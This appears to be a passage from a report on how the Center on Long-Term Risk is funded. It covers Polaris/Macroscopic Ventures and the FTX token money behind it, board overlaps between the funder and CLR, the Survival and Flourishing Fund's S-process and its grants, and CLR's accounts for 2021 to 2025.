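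The funder's resources have grown enormously since then. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025. A grant of $500,000 a year would be about 0.05% of that, so a shortage of money probably does not explain why it made no further grants. CLR was still hoping for a large institutional grant in 2023. The doubts that Open Philanthropy published in 2019 concerned EAF's work up to that point and came with a $1 million grant, so they do not by themselves explain why no second grant followed.

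## Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic Ventures

By late 2020 a second institution, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), had committed funding to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded CERR in Switzerland in 2019, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2024 records that CERR became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and Macroscopic Ventures in early 2025.

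The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had to win over Open Philanthropy, whose staff had doubts about its work, but people from EAF's circle ran CERR from the start. Althaus had sat on EAF's board and co-written the 2016 article that defined s-risks. Vollmer had co-written EAF's plans for 2019 and its communication guidelines. Donnelly brought most of the money.

CERR is an association (*Verein*), a Swiss legal form with members and a board but no owners. In June 2026, OnlineInfo, a site that republishes Swiss commercial register entries, listed Donnelly as president of the board, Althaus as vice-president, and Vollmer and Kestenholz as members. Donnelly can sign for the association only with another authorized person, so he can't formally commit its money alone. CERR's official purpose is to improve the quality of life of future generations, mainly through research on avoiding technological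 risks. It has had an outside auditor since October 2020, according to Moneyhouse, a Swiss company directory.

### A fortune from FTX

Most of CERR's early wealth seems to have come from a digital token created by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange co-founded by Sam Bankman-Fried that went bankrupt in November 2022. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the connection in February 2023, and the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarizes the newspaper's account. Donnelly was one of the first employees at Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange opened in 2019.

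FTX let early employees buy its token, FTT, for 5 cents each, a few weeks before public trading opened at $1. At Donnelly's request, FTX exchanged $562,000 of his salary for about 11.2 million tokens and sent them to CERR. They were worth $11.2 million at the opening price. CERR made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly was still working at FTX. He left later in 2020 to spend more time on the foundation.

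EAF had valued a very good earning-to-give job at $250,000 a year. Donnelly gave up a little more than twice that amount, but the discount on the tokens made his gift worth as much as 45 years of donations at $250,000 a year. His lawyer, Jason Halperin, said Donnelly had intended to give part of his income to charity since he joined Alameda in 2017.

There is little doubt about the link to FTX, but the two sides describe it differently. Donnelly's own lawyer supplied the salary and token figures, and the grant appears in the foundation's financial statements. In *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from the law firm Mintz, Halperin says that the tokens were his client's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds", and that nobody has accused Donnelly of misconduct. Halperin was speaking for a client, but the distinction matters because the people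 who wind up a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money it gave away, which would be harder if the money was really an employee's pay. No public court ruling appears to have settled the question for Polaris.

The share of the foundation's later wealth that came from the tokens is less certain. The *Journal* put it at more than half, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site. One of Donnelly's colleagues at FTX and Alameda also gave tokens, worth only $30,000. Other donors may have contributed too.

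When FTX failed, Polaris had about $30 million in an account there, a fifth of its assets. Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account for cents on the dollar. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* states that Polaris had filed a motion to unlock the money, but the other summaries of the *Journal*'s report do not mention one. CryptoSlate is a weak source here because it also says the charity made $150 million by selling its tokens at $1 each, when selling 11.2 million tokens at that price would bring in $11.2 million.

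### From $45 million to $550 million, and down again

The foundation's reported size changed greatly within two years. The first four figures in the table below come from successive versions of its EA Forum entry. The entry takes the earliest figure from CLR's plans for 2021, so that figure came from an organization the foundation funded.

| Date | Reported size | What the figure measures | Source |
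|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | About $45 million | Equity | EA Forum |
| Late May 2021 | About $350 million | Equity, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
| September 2021 | About $550 million | Equity, mostly illiquid | EA Forum |
| July 2022 | About $200 million | Assets | EA Forum |
| February 2023 | About $150 million, with $30 million stuck at FTX | Assets | CryptoPotato |

All five figures are in US dollars. If an editor mistakenly put a dollar sign on an amount in Swiss francs, that would explain very little of a fall from 550 to 200, because a franc was worth only slightly more than a dollar in those years.

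The switch from equity to assets doesn't explain the fall either. Equity is assets minus debts, so CERR must have had at least $550 million in assets in September 2021, and those assets shrank by at least $350 million, or 64 percent, in about ten months. Grants account for little of this. The two large commitments CERR had announced by then total $18 million, about 5 percent of the fall, and it may not have paid out all of that money yet.

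The most likely explanation for the difference between the two figures is that cryptocurrency prices rose steeply in 2021 and fell heavily in the first half of 2022. A foundation that had received most of its wealth in tokens, and perhaps still held many of them, would have become much richer and then much poorer through price changes alone, so the figures can both be right. This is an inference from the timing, because the EA Forum gives totals without a breakdown of what CERR owned. FTX's bankruptcy came too late to be the cause, since it happened four months after the $200 million figure.

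### What illiquid wealth means for grantees

An asset is illiquid if its owner can't sell it quickly without accepting a much lower price. Shares in a private company are illiquid because they don't trade on a public exchange, and the company may restrict who can buy them. A very large holding of one token can be illiquid even if the token trades every day, because selling it all at once would push the price down.

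Suppose a foundation has $5 million in cash and $45 million in shares of a private company, and has promised research groups $4 million a year. Its cash will last 15 months. After that it can pay only if it finds a buyer for some of the shares, even though its assets on paper would cover more than 12 years of grants. If the shares lose half their value in the meantime, those assets fall to $27.5 million, before subtracting any grants. The research groups may not notice a problem until the cash is gone and the foundation has to sell shares at a bad price, delay payments or promise fewer grants.

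So CERR's $550 million in 2021 was a poor measure of what it could give away that year. Money in a recipient's own account was safer than a promise of the same amount, and CLR's reserves policy makes a similar distinction. CLR aims to hold at least three months of operating costs in its own bank accounts, and at least six months counting money that funders have committed but not yet paid.

Polaris invested in AI companies. The EA Forum's current entry on Macroscopic lists Anthropic's Series A and Series B among its past investments but doesn't give the amounts. In these rounds, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made its first two large sales of shares to outside investors. Its value has grown greatly since then, which may explain how a foundation with about $120 million outside FTX in early 2023 could plan, three years later, to give out or invest up to $100 million a year. A recovery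 in cryptocurrency prices or new donors could also have contributed.

A funder concerned with AI has a reason to own such shares. If AI advances faster than most people expect, the shares will probably gain value, so the funder will have more to give when research on the risks is most urgent. But owning them gives the funder a financial interest in a company that its grantees may need to criticize. Anyone who buys new shares in an AI company also helps pay for more powerful AI. Whether that makes s-risks more or less likely depends largely on whether the company is more careful than the competitors that would otherwise lead, and people who work on AI risks disagree about this.

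### The grants

CERR's largest published grant was a $15 million commitment that created the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which announced its launch through a commentary in the journal *Nature* on May 4, 2021. The commitment equaled a third of CERR's total assets in late 2020, but only about 4 percent by the end of May 2021 because those assets had grown.

The $15 million was a commitment, so CAIF did not necessarily have the money in 2021. The EA Forum's entry *Cooperative AI Foundation* calls it an endowment, which a charity usually invests and spends over many years. CAIF could then plan much further ahead than CLR.

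The founding notice from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) includes a statement by CERR, which described itself as a nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. CERR supported CAIF's aim of making advanced AI better at cooperating "for the benefit of all humanity". The statement contains nothing about suffering, but CLR's staff advised on setting up CAIF and helped with its administration at the start.

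The $15 million that CERR put into a neighbouring field was more than eight times CLR's budget for 2021. In September 2021, CERR also promised Carnegie Mellon University $3 million towards a new research group led by Vincent Conitzer, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. A funder that wanted to spend millions on research into conflict between AI systems would have had difficulty doing so through CLR alone, because a charity with about 15 employees can't match a university's students, professors and computing facilities.

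Later grants went to a wider range of recipients. The EA Forum lists the Institute for Law and AI and New York University's program on mind, ethics and policy, which studies the interests of nonhuman minds. The program announced a $6 million endowment in May 2024, but the forum's entry doesn't give Polaris's share of it. Granted AI, a grant-search website, also lists Rethink Priorities, a research organization in the effective altruism movement, and Eleos AI, which works on AI welfare. The website puts the foundation's 2024 grants at about $10 million but gives no source.

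Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the same figure but took it from the forum, so it is not independent confirmation. The bulletin ranks Macroscopic fourth among funders of AI safety for 2025, after Coefficient Giving with about $400 million, Longview Philanthropy with $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million. Macroscopic's rank may be slightly too high, because the $30 million appears to cover all its causes, including some outside AI safety.

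Macroscopic plans to spend even more in 2026. The bulletin, citing a job advertisement, projects that it will donate $100 million. But the organization's profile on the job site Idealist gives "up to $100M annually in grants and investments", so part of the money could be invested rather than donated. The profile also describes a fast-growing team of 14.

Nobody has published a list of grants from CERR or its successors to CLR with dates and amounts. CLR's total income for 2024 was £2,310,362, or roughly $3 million, which is a tenth of what Macroscopic gave away in 2025, and Macroscopic did not supply all of it. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant was similarly small for the funder and large for the recipient. As Macroscopic grows, CLR could become a steadily smaller part of its work even if Macroscopic gives it the same amount each year.

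### From decision theory to dictators

CERR first described its interests as a list of academic subjects. The EA Forum page *Polaris Ventures*, last edited in December 2023, lists AI, decision theory, game theory, cause prioritization, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies. Decision theory is the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Population ethics is about how to compare futures with different numbers of people. These subjects are close to CLR's own research and are of interest mainly to scholars.

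By April 2026 the forum's entry listed problems instead. Macroscopic wanted to reduce existential risks from conflict, prevent malevolent or fanatical people from using AI to cause a catastrophe, and improve the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer (AI welfare). Its methods for preventing misuse include compute governance, or controlling access to the chips that AI needs, and information security, which can stop people from stealing powerful models. The Idealist profile also lists animal welfare, and the bulletin also lists a program on reason and democracy.

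All three problems on the forum's list are clearly connected to s-risks. AI systems might carry out threats in a conflict. A sadistic dictator with control of advanced AI could inflict suffering on purpose and might be impossible to remove. Althaus had written about this danger with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). If AI systems can suffer, companies might create billions of miserable ones by accident.

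Yet someone with no interest in s-risks could support every item on the list. A person who cares mainly about human survival has good reason to keep powerful AI away from fanatics, and the forum's entry refers to existential risks. The $30 million of 2025 is therefore not a measure of s-risk funding, although some of it may do more to reduce s-risks than money given explicitly for that purpose. For example, a grant to secure an AI company's computers could protect the world from a cruel regime even if it funded no research on suffering.

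The change may also be smaller than it looks. In June 2026, the legal purpose in the Swiss register still listed the old academic subjects, along with a clause allowing work on reducing animal suffering. Cooperative AI, the subject of the two big commitments in 2021, was still on the list of priorities in 2026. Macroscopic has mostly moved from studying questions to acting on some of the answers, and from the small circle of s-risk researchers to institutions in law, policy and computer security.

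### Two boards with the same people

The closest ties between the funder and CLR were on their boards. When CLR became a British charity on July 7, 2021, its three trustees were Donnelly (the chair), Vollmer and Kestenholz, all of whom had co-founded CERR. The dates in the Center on Long-term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2021–22 show that, for the first two months, every CLR trustee was a founder of one of its funders.

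The overlap shrank in stages. Max Daniel joined the board on September 13, 2021, and Kestenholz left two days later. After Baumann and Linh Chi Nguyen joined, two of the five trustees were founders of CERR. On July 3, 2023, Donnelly resigned and Stefan Torges, who had run CLR's operations, became a trustee. Since then Vollmer has been the only founder of the grantmaker among CLR's trustees, and the accounts for 2024 still list him.

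Donnelly's exact position at Polaris while he chaired CLR is less clear. He was a co-founder and the largest known donor, and he had left FTX to work on it. The Swiss register entry of June 2026 lists him as president but gives no start date. He was very probably one of the most powerful people at Polaris between 2021 and 2023, and he may have been president throughout.

A shared chair is not necessarily improper. British charity law requires trustees to act in the interests of the charity they govern, and CLR says it follows a conflict-of-interest policy in all its decisions. A founder of the grantmaker could also warn CLR early if money was running short. But a trustee who disagreed with Donnelly about strategy would have been disagreeing with someone with a large say over CLR's future income.

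According to CLR's accounts, Polaris "provides funding to CLR", and CLR has also advised on Polaris's grantmaking in the past. The accounts do not identify which grants CLR advised on. It made sense to ask CLR's researchers, who knew more than almost anyone about who could do useful work on conflict between AI systems, but they had an interest in the answer because CLR was competing for the same money.

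They also don't state how much Polaris paid, but they disclose £2,731,439 from unnamed related parties in the 18 months to the end of 2022. Polaris was probably one of these parties, given the shared trustees, but EAF, which also supported CLR, may have been another.

Staff have also moved between the organizations. Jesse Clifton, the Macroscopic grantmaking officer on CAIF's board, was on CLR's senior management team until January 2025 and used to lead its largest research program, on the causes of conflict between AI systems. His knowledge of the research could help Macroscopic judge applications in this field, including any from his former colleagues.

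## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn is the largest donor to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) whose gifts outsiders can date and add up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists four grants to CLR between 2021 and 2026, totaling $3,107,000, and all but $155,000 of that appears to be Tallinn's money. His share is nearly three times what Open Philanthropy gave CLR in 2019. Macroscopic Ventures may have given more than Tallinn, but nobody has published the amounts.

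Tallinn, who helped create Skype, became worried about advanced AI after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, and he has given money to all three organizations through SFF. He therefore came to philanthropy through concern about human extinction, whereas CLR's founders started from a concern with suffering.

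SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and finds people to assess them, and donors then pay for the grants. Its first money, about $2 million in 2019, came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had funded. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, co-founded that charity and then set up SFF with Tallinn's support. In the early rounds, SFF paid many grants from its own account. Since 2021, named donors have paid for them, and Tallinn provided most of the money until 2025. He gave 92 percent of it in the second round of 2021 and was the only funder of the main round in 2025.

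Tallinn does not pick most of the recipients himself. SFF's assessors use his published priorities as a guide but may recommend applications that fall outside them. SFF's stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. That doesn't mention suffering, but sentient life would clearly not be flourishing in a future with astronomical suffering.

### How the S-process works

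The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates most of its donors' money through the S-process, which Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed. The S stands for "simulation" and is unrelated to s-risks. SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes the process most clearly.

The funders first agree on a panel of "recommenders", usually six people, who read the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good a first sum of money would do for an applicant, and how much each further sum would add. These values usually fall as the amount rises. For example, the first $50,000 might save a researcher's job, while the tenth might pay for a conference of little value. SFF calls the resulting curve a marginal value function.

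The funder likewise estimates how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct a first sum, and then a larger one. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time assigning some money to the applicant for whom the next dollar would do the most good, according to that recommender's estimates.

The recommenders discuss the results, revise their figures and run the algorithm again. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. Their figures become final at the end of the last meeting. The funder can then adjust the amounts, and he can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

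### One enthusiast and two sceptics

Suppose a funder has $60,000 and lets each of three recommenders, Anna, Ben and Clara, direct $20,000. The applicants are a vaccine laboratory, an AI policy group and an s-risk group. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks the first, second and third $10,000 given to each applicant would do.

| Recommender | Vaccine laboratory | AI policy group | S-risk group |
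|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 8, 5 | 7, 4, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 6, 5, 3 | 9, 7, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Clara | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 10, 9, 4 |

The algorithm assigns $10,000 on each turn. Anna's money goes to the laboratory, Ben's to the policy group and Clara's to the s-risk group. On her next turn, Anna values a second $10,000 for the laboratory at 8 and a second $10,000 for the policy group at 4, so the laboratory gets her money again. Ben and Clara also stay with their favourites. Each applicant ends up with $20,000, so the s-risk group gets a third of the money even though two of the three recommenders think it nearly worthless.

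A majority vote would have given the s-risk group nothing. Averaging the three recommenders' values would have given it $10,000, because Clara's value of 10 raises the average for the group's first $10,000 to 3.7, which is higher than the 3.3 average for the laboratory's third $10,000.

Clara can't get more for the s-risk group by exaggerating. If she multiplies all her figures by 100, her order of preference stays the same and she still has $20,000 to direct. Under a simple average, the same exaggeration would have gotten the s-risk group $30,000.

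A recommender with unusual interests, like Clara, benefits from the others' grants because she can leave the popular applicants to them. Suppose she values the laboratory's first $10,000 at 12, which is more than she values any grant to the s-risk group. By her turn, Anna has already funded that $10,000, and Clara values the laboratory's second $10,000 at only 3, so her money goes to the s-risk group.

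Clara's influence still depends on the funder. If he lets her direct only $10,000 and lets Anna direct the other $10,000, the s-risk group gets $10,000 and the laboratory $30,000. Anna and Ben may also talk Clara out of the s-risk grant, and the funder can remove it at the end.

One enthusiastic recommender can therefore secure a grant for an unusual cause, as long as the funder trusts that person with enough money and does not overrule the result. SFF intends this, and according to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the system generally favours applications that excite at least one recommender rather than those that excite every recommender.

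### The grants to CLR

The table below lists every SFF grant to CLR. The 2021 and 2023 totals come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 and 2026 totals are the amounts SFF expected donors to pay out.

| Round | Source of the money | Receiving charity | Grant to CLR | Round total | CLR's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc. | $1,218,000 | $9.6 million | 12.7% |
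| First half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | CLR | $1,327,000 | $21 million | 6.3% |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | CLR | $200,000 | $34.9 million | 0.6% |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | CLR | $207,000 and $155,000 | $63.6 million | 0.6% |

SFF warns that a few of these recommendations may never become grants if the payment is too difficult to arrange. CLR names SFF as an institutional donor, so CLR received at least some of the money.

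The 2021 grant went through the American affiliate of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), although CLR had become a separate British charity that July. Anyone who looks for CLR in SFF's column of receiving charities will therefore miss $1.2 million. EAF could also appear to be the donor in CLR's own records. If CLR treated the American affiliate as a related party, some of the £2.7 million it reported from related parties in its first 18 months may have originally come from Tallinn.

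In the first round, in 2021, only the Long-Term Future Fund, which itself makes grants to people working on the long-term future, received more than CLR. In the second, in 2023, CLR's grant was the fourth largest of 30 and nearly twice the average. By 2025 its grant was about half the average.

CLR's grant fell by 85 percent between 2023 and 2025 while the round's total rose by two-thirds, so lack of money can't explain the drop. CLR had more competition, since SFF recommended 88 grants in 2025. It may also have asked for less, the recommenders may have thought that other funders would cover its needs, or the new panel may have liked its work less. SFF doesn't publish applicants' requests or the recommenders' figures, so outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

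Moskovitz, whose fortune had financed Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to EAF, funded s-risk research again through SFF's 2026 grant. SFF lists the two donors and the two amounts in the same order, so his share was presumably $155,000. SFF's recommenders evaluated the grant, so it is not evidence that the staff of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, had changed their minds about the field.

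### What the recommenders thought

SFF's announcements for 2021, 2023 and 2025 give no reasons for the grants to CLR. They explain the amounts only as the result of figures entered by recommenders and funders. Recommenders may publish their own figures if they protect the anonymity of colleagues who want it. In 2023 they could also publicly disown a grant, but nobody disowned any of the 30 grants, which suggests at most that no one on the panel objected strongly to CLR.

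The size of the early grants is more informative. If the six recommenders in 2021 had each directed an equal share of the money, about $1.6 million, a single supporter would have had to give three-quarters of that share to CLR. Probably at least two recommenders supported CLR, or Tallinn gave one supporter a larger share or added money himself. In 2023 an equal share would have been $3.5 million, so one recommender could have funded CLR's whole grant with 38 percent of it.

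More detail is available for 2025. That year's panel had twelve recommenders: six in a Main Track and three each in tracks for fairness and freedom. There was also a simulated thirteenth, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose figures were an average of the other twelve's, weighted so that each person had equal influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down CLR's $200,000 by track:

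| Recommenders | Money they directed in total | Amount for CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $0 |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $83,000 |
| Fairness Track | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | $117,000 |

CLR received 3.3 percent of the money allocated by the average, but only 0.6 percent of what the Freedom Track directed. This seems to fit better with several people rating CLR fairly well, but not near the top of their lists, than with one strong supporter who had a large budget. But a single very high score can also raise an average, as Clara's did, so the figures can't confirm either explanation.

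The zero from the Main Track is a little surprising, because one of its members was Nate Soares of MIRI, who had praised CLR in a testimonial for its 2023 appeal. It doesn't show that he had changed his mind, since he may have admired CLR but thought the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, or the other recommenders' money may already have met the need he saw.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is the only person named on more than one of these three panels. He was a recommender in 2021 and sat on the Freedom Track in 2025. CLR received money both times, but each panel also had anonymous members, so his membership doesn't show that he was responsible for the grants.

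### Planning around irregular grants

From 2021 to 2026, the grants to CLR average about $518,000 a year, close to the $500,000 a year that EAF got from Open Philanthropy. But no single year's total was close to that average. CLR got more than $1.2 million in both 2021 and 2023, nothing in 2022 or 2024, and much smaller sums after that. SFF lists only successful applicants, so we can't tell whether it turned CLR down in the years without grants or CLR didn't apply.

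CLR could have spread each of the first two grants over two years, giving it $609,000 a year and then about $664,000 a year, which is steady enough to plan around. The grant fell sharply in 2025. If a charity employed six researchers at $100,000 each on grants of the earlier size, a $200,000 grant would pay only two of them for a year. The charity would have to pay the other four from its reserves, find another donor or let them go. At the rate of spending CLR planned for 2021, the first grant would cover eight months of work and the 2025 grant less than six weeks.

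Applicants can hardly predict how much they will receive. SFF itself expected to distribute about $10 million in the first half of 2023 but distributed $21 million. In 2026 it expected at most $28 million for the main round but recommended more than twice that. Even in these generous rounds, an applicant's grant depended on who was on the panel and how much the panelists valued the other applicants' work.

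SFF answers applicants fairly quickly. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), applications for the second round of 2021 were due by August 23, and SFF planned to distribute the money at the end of November. SFF also offers "speculation grants", which applicants can receive before a round ends and which it normally deducts from the final amount. In 2025, 82 of the 88 recommended grants came with one. CLR received none in 2023 or 2025, so it had to wait for the full result in both rounds.

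All four grants were for general support, so CLR could spend them on its own researchers or add them to its reserves. None was a matching pledge, a type of grant SFF introduced in 2025 that the donor pays only if the recipient also raises money from others. SFF wanted these pledges to make recipients less dependent on it, and it gave applicants who accepted them a boost in the evaluation. Grants without this condition were easier for CLR to plan around, but they gave other donors no extra reason to contribute.

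### Other recipients

SFF lists no grants to the Center for Reducing Suffering or the Cooperative AI Foundation. Two of its recipients work on related subjects. The Sentience Institute, which EAF helped start in 2017, received $50,000 in the first half of 2022. Modeling Cooperation, a research project whose name suggests an overlap with CLR's interest in conflict between AI systems, received up to $464,000 over six rounds between 2019 and 2026. SFF describes these grants as general support and does not connect them with s-risks, so they don't belong in a total for s-risk research.

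Tallinn may also have supported s-risk researchers indirectly. Between 2021 and 2023, he gave almost $2.8 million through SFF to the Long-Term Future Fund, which could have passed some of it on to individuals who study s-risks. According to SFF, he was also the largest funder in a 2023 round of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. SFF's list would not show how much of that money, if any, went to work on s-risks.

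## The Center on Long-Term Risk's accounts, 2021–2025

In late 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) told donors that "recent events" had left it short of money. It had already cut its original 2023 budget by 30 percent, and its staff had volunteered to take lower pay. Even with these savings, it could operate for only six months without new income. On its transparency page, CLR still gives the shortfall as the reason its 2023 budget was much smaller than its 2022 budget.

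CLR set three fundraising goals:

| Goal | Amount | Resulting runway | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Time to seek a large institutional grant in the first half of 2023 |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | Undoing some of the cuts |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | A slightly larger team |

If the minimal goal assumed the reduced budget, three extra months cost $750,000, or $250,000 a month. At that rate, six extra months would have cost $1.5 million, so the other $670,000 of the main goal was presumably for undoing cuts. A reader asked whether a $1,000 gift would be wasted if CLR missed its goals. CLR replied that it might have to shrink if it missed even the lowest goal, but was very unlikely to become insolvent in the short term.

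CLR did not say which events it meant, but it most likely meant the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Polaris Ventures (now Macroscopic Ventures), one of CLR's main funders, had about $30 million in an account there, and Polaris's co-founder Ruairi Donnelly chaired CLR's board. CLR called the shortfall short-term and hoped to know more within a few months, which is consistent with a funder not yet knowing how much it had lost. One commenter on the appeal also seems to have assumed that CLR no longer had a big donor.

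Polaris still had about $120 million outside FTX in early 2023. CLR spent about $2.5 million that year, so in theory Polaris could have paid all of CLR's costs for almost 50 years. But much of its wealth may have been hard to sell, and it may have worried that the people winding up FTX would try to reclaim past gifts. Either would have been a good reason to hold on to its cash. Falling cryptocurrency prices had also shrunk Polaris's assets well before November 2022, so FTX may have been only the last of several losses.

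### The recovery

CLR's audited accounts show that it was in a much stronger financial position at the end of 2024 than two years earlier. Taken alone, the figures in the Charity Commission's *Financial history* for CLR suggest growing trouble: income fell from £3.38 million to £3.04 million and then to £2.31 million, while spending rose from £1.72 million to £2.36 million. In the table below, "free reserves" means unrestricted funds minus the value of equipment and office fittings, which CLR can't use to pay salaries.

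| Period | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Free reserves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 7, 2021 to December 31, 2022 | £3,375,081 | £1,720,947 | £1,654,134 | £965,713 |
| 2023 | £3,043,328 | £2,007,736 | £1,035,592 | £2,274,071 |
| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £2,355,759 | −£45,397 | £2,506,078 |

The first period lasted almost 18 months, so its income was about £2.25 million a year. Income therefore rose in 2023 and then fell back. Some of the first period's income may also have been money raised earlier. CLR's work was moving from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) to the new charity at the time, and any cash reserves EAF handed over would have counted as donations. In October 2020 those reserves stood at $950,000. The accounts identify only £48,611 of furniture, equipment and building improvements as a gift from EAF.

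The first period lasted 18 months, but its spending covers roughly one year, because EAF still ran the research project until the end of 2021. In its first accounts, the Center on Long-Term Risk set a reserves target of three months' expenses at about £430,000, "based on spending in 2022". That is a quarter of £1.72 million, so the trustees also treated the whole period's spending as roughly one year's. On that basis, spending grew by about 17 percent in each of the next two years.

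Most of the growth in spending in 2023 came from depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of equipment and fittings over the years they are used. Without depreciation, spending rose by only 2.5 percent that year, from £1,676,005 to £1,717,219, as one would expect after a budget cut. It then rose by 21 percent in 2024.

These figures are also roughly consistent with CLR's claim that it had six months of runway. Its free reserves at the end of 2022 were £965,713, and in 2023 it spent about £143,000 a month before depreciation, so without new income the reserves would have lasted a little under seven months. However, CLR may have counted money that other charities held for it. CLR spent less per month than the $250,000 implied by its fundraising goals, perhaps because it was slow to hire or because EAF still paid some of its costs.

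In 2023, CLR received the large grant it had wanted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,327,000 from Jaan Tallinn in the first half of the year, almost twice the minimal goal. CLR saved about a third of its total income that year. It also wrote in its 2023 accounts that it wanted to raise its broader reserves target from six months to twelve over time. This target counts committed funding and money that other charities hold for CLR.

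At the end of 2024, CLR had enough free reserves for about 14 months at that year's rate of spending. It reported a small deficit for the year, but its cash rose by almost £450,000. Much of the difference came from depreciation, which reduced the reported result without using any cash. CLR had also set aside £115,000 for a bill it had not yet paid.

### An expensive office

CLR moved into a new London office before the shortfall. During its first 18 months it spent £607,975 on fixed assets, nearly all of it on fitting out the building. At late-2022 exchange rates, that was about $730,000, almost the same as the minimal fundraising goal. Future rent under a lease it could not cancel came to another £711,506, about three-quarters of its free reserves. CLR could ask its staff to take less pay in 2023, but it still had to pay £388,094 in rent.

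It later gave notice and left the building when the lease ended in 2024. The table compares office and staff costs.

| Period | Rent and maintenance | Staff costs |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £237,934 | £881,977 |
| 2023 | £441,025 | £937,419 |
| 2024 | £602,134 | £856,649 |

In 2024 CLR also set aside £115,000 for dilapidations, the repairs a tenant owes a landlord on leaving, although a year earlier it had expected no other significant costs from the move. It also wrote off the remaining £276,703 value of its fittings and furniture. Including rent and maintenance, office costs came to £993,837 that year, or 42 percent of total spending, compared with 36 percent for staff. Over all three periods, rent, maintenance, repairs and building work came to almost £2 million, about a third of CLR's spending.

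CLR's higher spending in 2024 therefore did not pay for more research. The more cautious of two plans in its *Budget* for that year put total spending at £2,263,719, close to the actual figure. But CLR spent about £407,000 less on staff than the £1,263,503 it had planned, and about £278,000 more on rent and maintenance than the £324,414 it had planned for its office.

The office was mostly a temporary expense. CLR's remaining lease commitments fell from £417,047 at the end of 2023 to £57,600 at the end of 2024. If its other costs stay the same, CLR could employ more people on a smaller income, so lower total spending in 2025 would not necessarily mean less research.

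Staff numbers are harder to compare because the counting method changed. The Charity Commission lists 15 employees for the first period, 13 for 2023 and 17 for 2024, but the first figure is a headcount, while the other two include part-time employees as fractions. CLR later restated the 15 as 9 on the second basis. If the 9 is an average over 18 months, and hardly anyone worked for the new charity in the first six, it corresponds to 13 or 14 people during 2022. In that case, the team stayed about the same size through the shortfall, and the rise from 9 to 13 does not reflect rapid hiring in 2023.

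CLR's average number of employees rose to 17 in 2024, even though staff costs fell by 9 percent and the number of employees earning at least £60,000 fell from nine to five. CLR may have replaced senior people with junior or temporary ones, or changed how it counted employees. In the report for that year, the trustees mention temporary contracts that were ending and a smaller community-building team, so the average of 17 is a poor guide to how many people worked there at the end of the year.

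### Grants and gifts

The accounts divide donated income into grants and donations. Grants made up 97.9 percent of it in the first period, 99.6 percent in 2023 and 92.4 percent in 2024. Individuals may have given more than the £8,904 recorded as donations in 2023.

But many individuals gave through EAF. According to a note in CLR's 2024 budget, EAF collects donations on CLR's behalf and "regrants them to our UK charity". CLR could therefore record many small gifts as a single grant, which makes the share of grants a better guide to how the money reached CLR than to who gave it.

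The donations line seems to consist mainly of direct gifts from British taxpayers. Under Gift Aid, the British government adds 25 pence to each pound that a taxpayer gives to a charity. In 2023, CLR received £2,207 in Gift Aid, almost exactly a quarter of its £8,904 in donations. In the first period, it received £4,693 in Gift Aid on £18,774 of donations, also about a quarter.

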